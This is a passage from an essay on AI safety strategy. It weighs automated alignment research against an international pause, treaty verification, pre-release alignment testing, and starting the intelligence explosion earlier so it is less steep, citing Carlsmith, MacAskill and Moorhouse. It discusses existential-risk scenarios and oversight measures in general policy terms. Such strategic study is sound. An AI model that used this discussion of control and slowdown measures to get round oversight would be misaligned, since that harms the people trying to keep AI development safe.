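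The institute's view counts mainly against automated alignment research. A long international pause would need reliable data-centre inspections, one of the coordination tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want developed sooner. Carlsmith adds that AI could help develop enhanced human researchers, for example through better brain scanning. Someone who shares the institute's pessimism could reasonably work on treaty verification but not on most of the other tools.

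Carlsmith also lists some less philosophical worries, such as companies using the promise of AI for safety as cover for building dangerous systems, and people becoming complacent about how much work remains for humans. Qureshi replies that speeding up protective technology and slowing down dangerous technology can happen at the same time. That is possible in principle, but one person can't do both full-time, so moving 30% of the people who work on existential risk into applications would take some of them away from slowing AI down.

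MacAskill and Moorhouse, who support building these tools, also list ways to slow the intelligence explosion. A leading country and its allies could build a large enough lead to proceed carefully during the fastest period. They might keep the lead by agreement, if they could credibly promise to share the benefits. Governments could also adopt rules that make sense in their own right, such as compulsory tests for alignment and dangerous abilities before release. Such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would favour the countries that ignored them.

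Their remaining proposal is to start the explosion earlier, so that it is less steep. Suppose AI software can become 1,000 times more efficient before a shortage of computing power stops further gains. If AI begins improving itself before any of these gains have been made, it can quickly double its efficiency about ten times. If researchers have already achieved a tenfold gain at an ordinary pace, fewer than seven doublings remain. The fastest period is then shorter, and people have longer to benefit from good AI advice before the hardest decisions.

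This proposal conflicts with the worry about lost preparation time, because it treats faster AI progress now as a benefit. Which consideration matters more depends on whether people would make better use of extra months before the explosion or during it, when they would have stronger tools but more to deal with. The proposal also gives an ideal excuse to a company that wants to race anyway. And it made more sense in March 2025 than it does after METR's finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, because starting early is no longer possible if the steep part has already begun.
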